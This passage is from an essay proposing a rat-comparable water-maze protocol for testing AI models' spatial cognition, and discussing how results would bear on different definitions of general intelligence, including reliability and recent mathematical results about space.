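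New animal data would be better still. A pool two metres across, surrounded by six objects, would copy the hall at one-tenth scale. Forty rats could each learn a different one of the 40 layouts, so that their result, like the model's, would apply to other layouts. If they all learned the same one, the result would apply to other rats but not necessarily beyond that layout. The model's result would not apply to other models.

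The rats and the model should have the same amount of exploration, measured in distance relative to the size of the arena, and the same number of learning trials. A long delay before the probe trial would handicap the rats but not a model that still has its earlier images in its input. Morris reports in *Spatial memory* that rats' memory of a place they had visited once was consistently detectable after six hours but not reliably after 24.

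Twenty learning trials could produce up to 1,200 sets of images, which may be more than some models accept. If so, the experimenters should give both the animal and the model fewer trials rather than deleting some of the model's images as the SPACE team had to.

Final success alone is a poor basis for comparison. A rat and a model might both find the goal in 90% of their last trials, even if one learned its location in two trials and the other took 18. Experimenters should plot success on each of the first 20 trials. They should also compare mistakes, such as how far from the goal each subject searches, whether it returns to the old location after the goal moves, and which way it errs after an unannounced displacement.

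People should take the test too, using the same images and controls as the model. If they can't find the goal either, the images probably contain too little information, and a model's failure would not be evidence that it lacks spatial cognition.

Finally, the experimenters must fix each model's interface before the test begins. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports that most of four language models failed at text mazes with a plain prompt but improved significantly when told to work out the maze's structure first. They also did better with a list of connections than with a drawn layout. An experimenter who chose the prompt after seeing the scores could support almost any conclusion. To prevent this, the experimenters would adjust the interface for each model on ten practice layouts, allow every model the same amount of tuning, then publish the settings and keep them unchanged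 during the test.

Results in animal tests also depend on how the test is set up. According to Morris, rats perform better in 19°C water than at the usual 25°C, but worse at 12°C. Researchers adjusted the water maze to suit rats, so giving a model some practice layouts is not special treatment.

### Which results would favour which view

| View | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
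| Current models lack spatial cognition | The leading models reach visible goals but stay near chance on the probe trial and the new doors, even with notes, while people succeed with the same images | A leading model passes both parts without code, and the controls rule out the rival explanations |
| Spatial ability is emerging | Newer general-purpose models pass where older ones failed, and their searches follow the rotated landmarks | Newer models do better on picture tests but no better here |
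| Learning from text, images and video is not enough | A model trained only on recordings fails, while an otherwise identical model that controlled the camera during training passes | The model trained only on recordings passes as well |
| Existing tests support neither verdict | Models' scores on existing spatial tests do not predict how they do here | Existing scores predict these results closely |

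The results may well be mixed. A model that passed the probe trial and the detour but failed at the new doors would have a memory for places and for which corridors connect, but could not work out a new direction. This would be evidence against saying it has no spatial cognition, but would not show that it has a cognitive map. If changing one sentence of the prompt turned a pass into a fail, the protocol would have the same weakness as the tests it was meant to improve on.

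For the third row, researchers need to train models specifically for the test. If a commercial model passed, that would show that it can navigate the test buildings, but not that it learned to do so from recordings.

### What the protocol cannot decide

Even a perfect score would not show whether the model had a single map or a set of linked vectors. A model could choose among the new doors by adding the vector from A to B to the vector from B to C, as Bouchekioua and colleagues think rats do. They also cite a 2020 artificial network that navigates by vectors and takes the shortcut in an exact replica of the sunburst maze. *Functional Considerations in Animal Navigation* argues that shortcuts are computationally rather simple, and that an animal can navigate without representing spatial relationships.

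Adding more rooms between A and C might help, because errors should build up with each vector in a chain. But a map assembled from the same trips would contain some of those errors too. Distinguishing a map from a chain of vectors would probably require changing the model's internal states, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi model.

The protocol can't equalise what the subjects learned before the test either. A laboratory rat may have spent its life in a cage, while a frontier model may have learned from videos of many buildings. If the model found the goal after fewer visits than the rat, that could be because it learns about places better or because it had much more preparation.

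## What the answer implies for claims of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means the same breadth of ability as a person. Failing this protocol would count heavily against a claim that the best available model has AGI if other abilities depend on spatial cognition, and less if spatial cognition is just one ability among many.

### Space as a foundation for other abilities

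At the end of their paper on SPACE, Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that they know of no animal or person that combines such advanced skill in higher cognition with such profound failure at basic spatial tasks. They add that researchers consider spatial cognition a prerequisite for higher cognition in animals, and that spatial problems can be a sign of wider disorders such as early Alzheimer's disease. By this reasoning, a model that writes good proofs but can't retrace a route has at most a partial intelligence. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also ask whether spatial weakness might cause some of the odd mistakes that models make on other tasks.

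Calling spatial cognition a "prerequisite" for general intelligence can mean two things. The causal claim is that a system can't develop advanced reasoning without spatial cognition. The component claim is that a system could develop advanced reasoning without it but still wouldn't be generally intelligent, because spatial cognition is part of general intelligence.

The evidence from animals is weaker support than it seems for the claim that reasoning depends on spatial cognition. A disease can damage both a patient's sense of direction and her reasoning without either depending on the other. Any animal that moves about has to find food and get home, so evolution has had little chance to produce one that reasons well but has no grasp of space. The absence of such an animal therefore doesn't show that such a mind is impossible.

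Machines don't share animals' history. Their developers can train them on proofs without ever making them look for food, so a model may have one ability but lack another that accompanies it in animals.

### Brooks's warning

In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist's first law is that people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and that the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". They assume the system can do whatever else a person with that skill could do. If a colleague can prove a hard theorem, we can safely assume that she can find the lecture hall. Ramakrishnan and colleagues quote Brooks's law and advise against assuming the same of a model that wins a mathematics olympiad.

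The warning also applies to failures. A person who couldn't retrace a corridor after watching a video of it would probably struggle with research mathematics too, but that inference relies on how abilities correlate in people. Brooks seems to have made this kind of mistake in the same 2024 essay, where he argued that language models "cannot reason at all". Their mathematical results have since made that claim outdated.

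### Mathematics about space

Mathematics is a good test of the causal claim because some of it is about space. An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated 4 December 2026. The conjecture was that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also the same in a stricter, "smooth" sense. The four-dimensional sphere is the counterpart, in five-dimensional space, of the surface of an ordinary ball.

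Two spaces have the same topology if some map matches their points one to one and is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly equivalent if some such map is also smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function *y* = *x*³. The function is smooth and its inverse, the cube root, is continuous, but the cube root has no finite slope at zero. This map therefore fails the smooth test, although another map between the same two lines passes it. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to find a space for which every possible map fails.

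Mathematicians distinguish spaces using invariants, which are quantities or algebraic objects that must agree if two spaces are equivalent. A simple invariant for surfaces is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. For a cube, it is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a square picture frame with cuts at the corners dividing the front and back into four pieces each, it is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The two surfaces therefore have different topologies, and someone could work this out from a list of parts without picturing either object.

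The invariants in the OpenAI papers are far more sophisticated but serve the same purpose. One proof uses Khovanov homology, an algebraic tool for distinguishing knots and links, and the other uses a "monopole" count. Morrison, who helped develop the method behind the Khovanov proof, notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that the monopole proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

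Another geometrical result of 2026 followed a similar pattern. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946. With four points, the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. The model's solution used algebraic number theory, which, according to The Decoder, the mathematicians involved had considered a far-fetched approach to a basic question about the plane.

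These results show that a model can answer very hard questions about space by methods that have little in common with navigating a building. A month before the Poincaré result, the leading public models still trailed people on TuringSpace's interactive puzzles. Together, the two findings suggest that advanced mathematics doesn't require human-level spatial ability.

The comparison has a weakness, though, because OpenAI's internal model didn't take the TuringSpace test and may be much better at spatial tasks than the public models. A less spectacular example avoids this problem by using one model for both abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-5 on tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, including written geometry, and none for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating and folding shapes.

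Even this doesn't refute every version of the causal claim. GPT-5 had some spatial ability, and a modest amount may be enough for mathematics. Human topologists often use drawings to think, and a model could have something comparable in its activations, which outsiders can't examine. Models also learn mathematics from people who had spatial cognition long before they could write a proof, so it may have been necessary for inventing geometry even if it isn't necessary for learning geometry from books.

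### How definitions of general intelligence treat space

The component claim is partly a matter of definition, so mathematics can't refute it. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from more than a century of studies of how people's test scores correlate. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

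Space isn't one of the ten. The items that involve it most come under three of them:

| Item | Example | Points available | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry (mathematics) | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 2 | 2 |
| Visual reasoning (visual processing) | Choose the net that can't fold into a cube | 2 | 0 |
| Spatial scanning (visual processing) | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 1 | 0 |
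| Visual working memory (working memory) | Say whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window | 4 | 1 |

The refrigerator question tests what Hendrycks and colleagues call spatial navigation memory, the item closest to an animal's cognitive map. Spatial navigation memory is one of four parts of visual working memory, along with recalling images, transforming them and answering questions about long videos. If the four parts count equally, a system that had no sense of location but was otherwise perfect would score 99 out of 100.

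Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total like this can mislead. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and recommend reporting the scores for all ten abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that can't retain anything new could count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the arithmetic mean. A system with 100% on nine abilities and 10% on visual processing has an arithmetic mean of 91%, but a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) of 79%. If the system had no visual processing at all, its geometric mean would be zero.

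*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's framework, which also has ten faculties and divides spatial abilities among them. Judging depth and locating objects belong to perception, while remembering where things were belongs to memory. The framework compares a system's score on each faculty with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. According to the paper, a system that lags behind people in any of the ten can't match the generality of human intelligence. But if researchers average the task scores within each faculty, a model's excellent memory for facts could offset its poor memory for places.

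*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives much more weight to acting in the world. Half of its generality score comes from sensing and movement, and the other half from the average of four cognitive abilities, including visual reasoning. Each ability gets 0, 0.5 or 1. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its "actuators or sensors".

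Economic definitions of general intelligence don't list abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject this criterion because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. A system could meet it without spatial cognition if it earned enough from work at a screen. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. Such a system would need spatial cognition to drive vans and repair boilers.

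The same evidence can therefore lead to very different verdicts. For example, a model might match a well-educated adult at everything except controlling a body, which it can't do, and spatial tasks, of which it can do only written geometry.

| Definition | Verdict on this model |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | More than 90%, so close to AGI but short of it |
| Burnell and colleagues | Not general if its spatial failures pull perception or memory below the human level, but otherwise it could pass |
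| *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* | 0.375 out of 1, because it scores zero for visual reasoning and for sensing and movement |
| $100 billion in profit | AGI, if its office work earns enough |
| Better and cheaper than people at almost all tasks | Fails |

People who disagree about whether such a model is generally intelligent may agree completely about what it can do. They would make more progress by stating their definitions of general intelligence and then arguing about whether those definitions give spatial cognition the right weight. The claim that spatial cognition is a component of general intelligence is least convincing under a definition based on profit, and most convincing under definitions that aim to match the full range of human abilities, because nearly every adult finds their way around daily.

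### What matching animals would add

If a model passed the whole protocol and did as well as rats, this would remove an objection to calling it general but would add little positive support by itself. Rats pass spatial tests but cannot do most of what people do. Ants can navigate too, and the small networks that Wijmans and colleagues trained could find their way through unfamiliar buildings but could do nothing else.

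If general intelligence is defined as having every human ability, failing a spatial test is more informative than passing it, because one well-controlled failure is enough to reject a claim of generality, while a pass leaves all the other abilities to check. Brooks's first law, that people usually overestimate an AI system's related abilities after seeing it perform a task, is a reason to check them. A rat that learns the water maze can also forage, avoid predators and cope with a changed environment, but a model that passes the same test may not have these abilities.

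Whether the model had practised similar tasks also matters. If it had not, passing would show that it could transfer what it had learned to a new kind of problem, which is much closer to what most people mean by generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the type of definition Hendrycks and colleagues use measures coverage of many domains, not transfer to novel conditions. A model could therefore improve its AGI score by practising each domain separately, without getting any better at handling unexpected problems.

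### Average success and reliability

Most spatial tests report average success, but a claim that a model can replace a person also depends on reliability. Suppose a hospital robot has to make 100 navigation decisions on a delivery round, and the round fails if any of them is wrong. If the robot gets 99% of decisions right, with independent errors, it will complete only 37% of its rounds. At 99.9%, it will complete 90%.

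That last improvement can be slow. Brooks estimates in *3 Laws of Robotics* that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the first laboratory demonstrations to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional nine of reliability. He attributes a similar problem in AI to a long tail of rare events, such as a tornado or a sheet of polystyrene blowing across the road. People handle these using abilities that have nothing to do with driving. His timetable is a rule of thumb from earlier technology, and language models have improved so quickly that it may not apply to them. But a rising average score is weak evidence that rare failures are disappearing.

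Models with the same average success rate can also fail in different ways. One model might always succeed in 75 of 100 buildings and always fail in the other 25. Another might have a 75% chance of success in every building. If each model tried every building three times, the first would succeed every time in 75 buildings and the second in only about 42. On TuringSpace, GPT-6 Astra was between these extremes, since its failures clustered on particular puzzles.

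The two models would need different repairs, and they weaken a claim of generality in different ways. The first lacks the competence to navigate some buildings, so it is not general, though users could keep it out of those buildings if they knew which ones they were. The second evidently has the competence to navigate every building, but it performs too erratically for anyone to depend on it.

A model could match a rat and still fall far short of the reliability that an economic definition of general intelligence requires for such work. Most of Tolman's rats missed the path that led closest to the food, and a courier who went to the wrong door that often would be too unreliable to keep the job.
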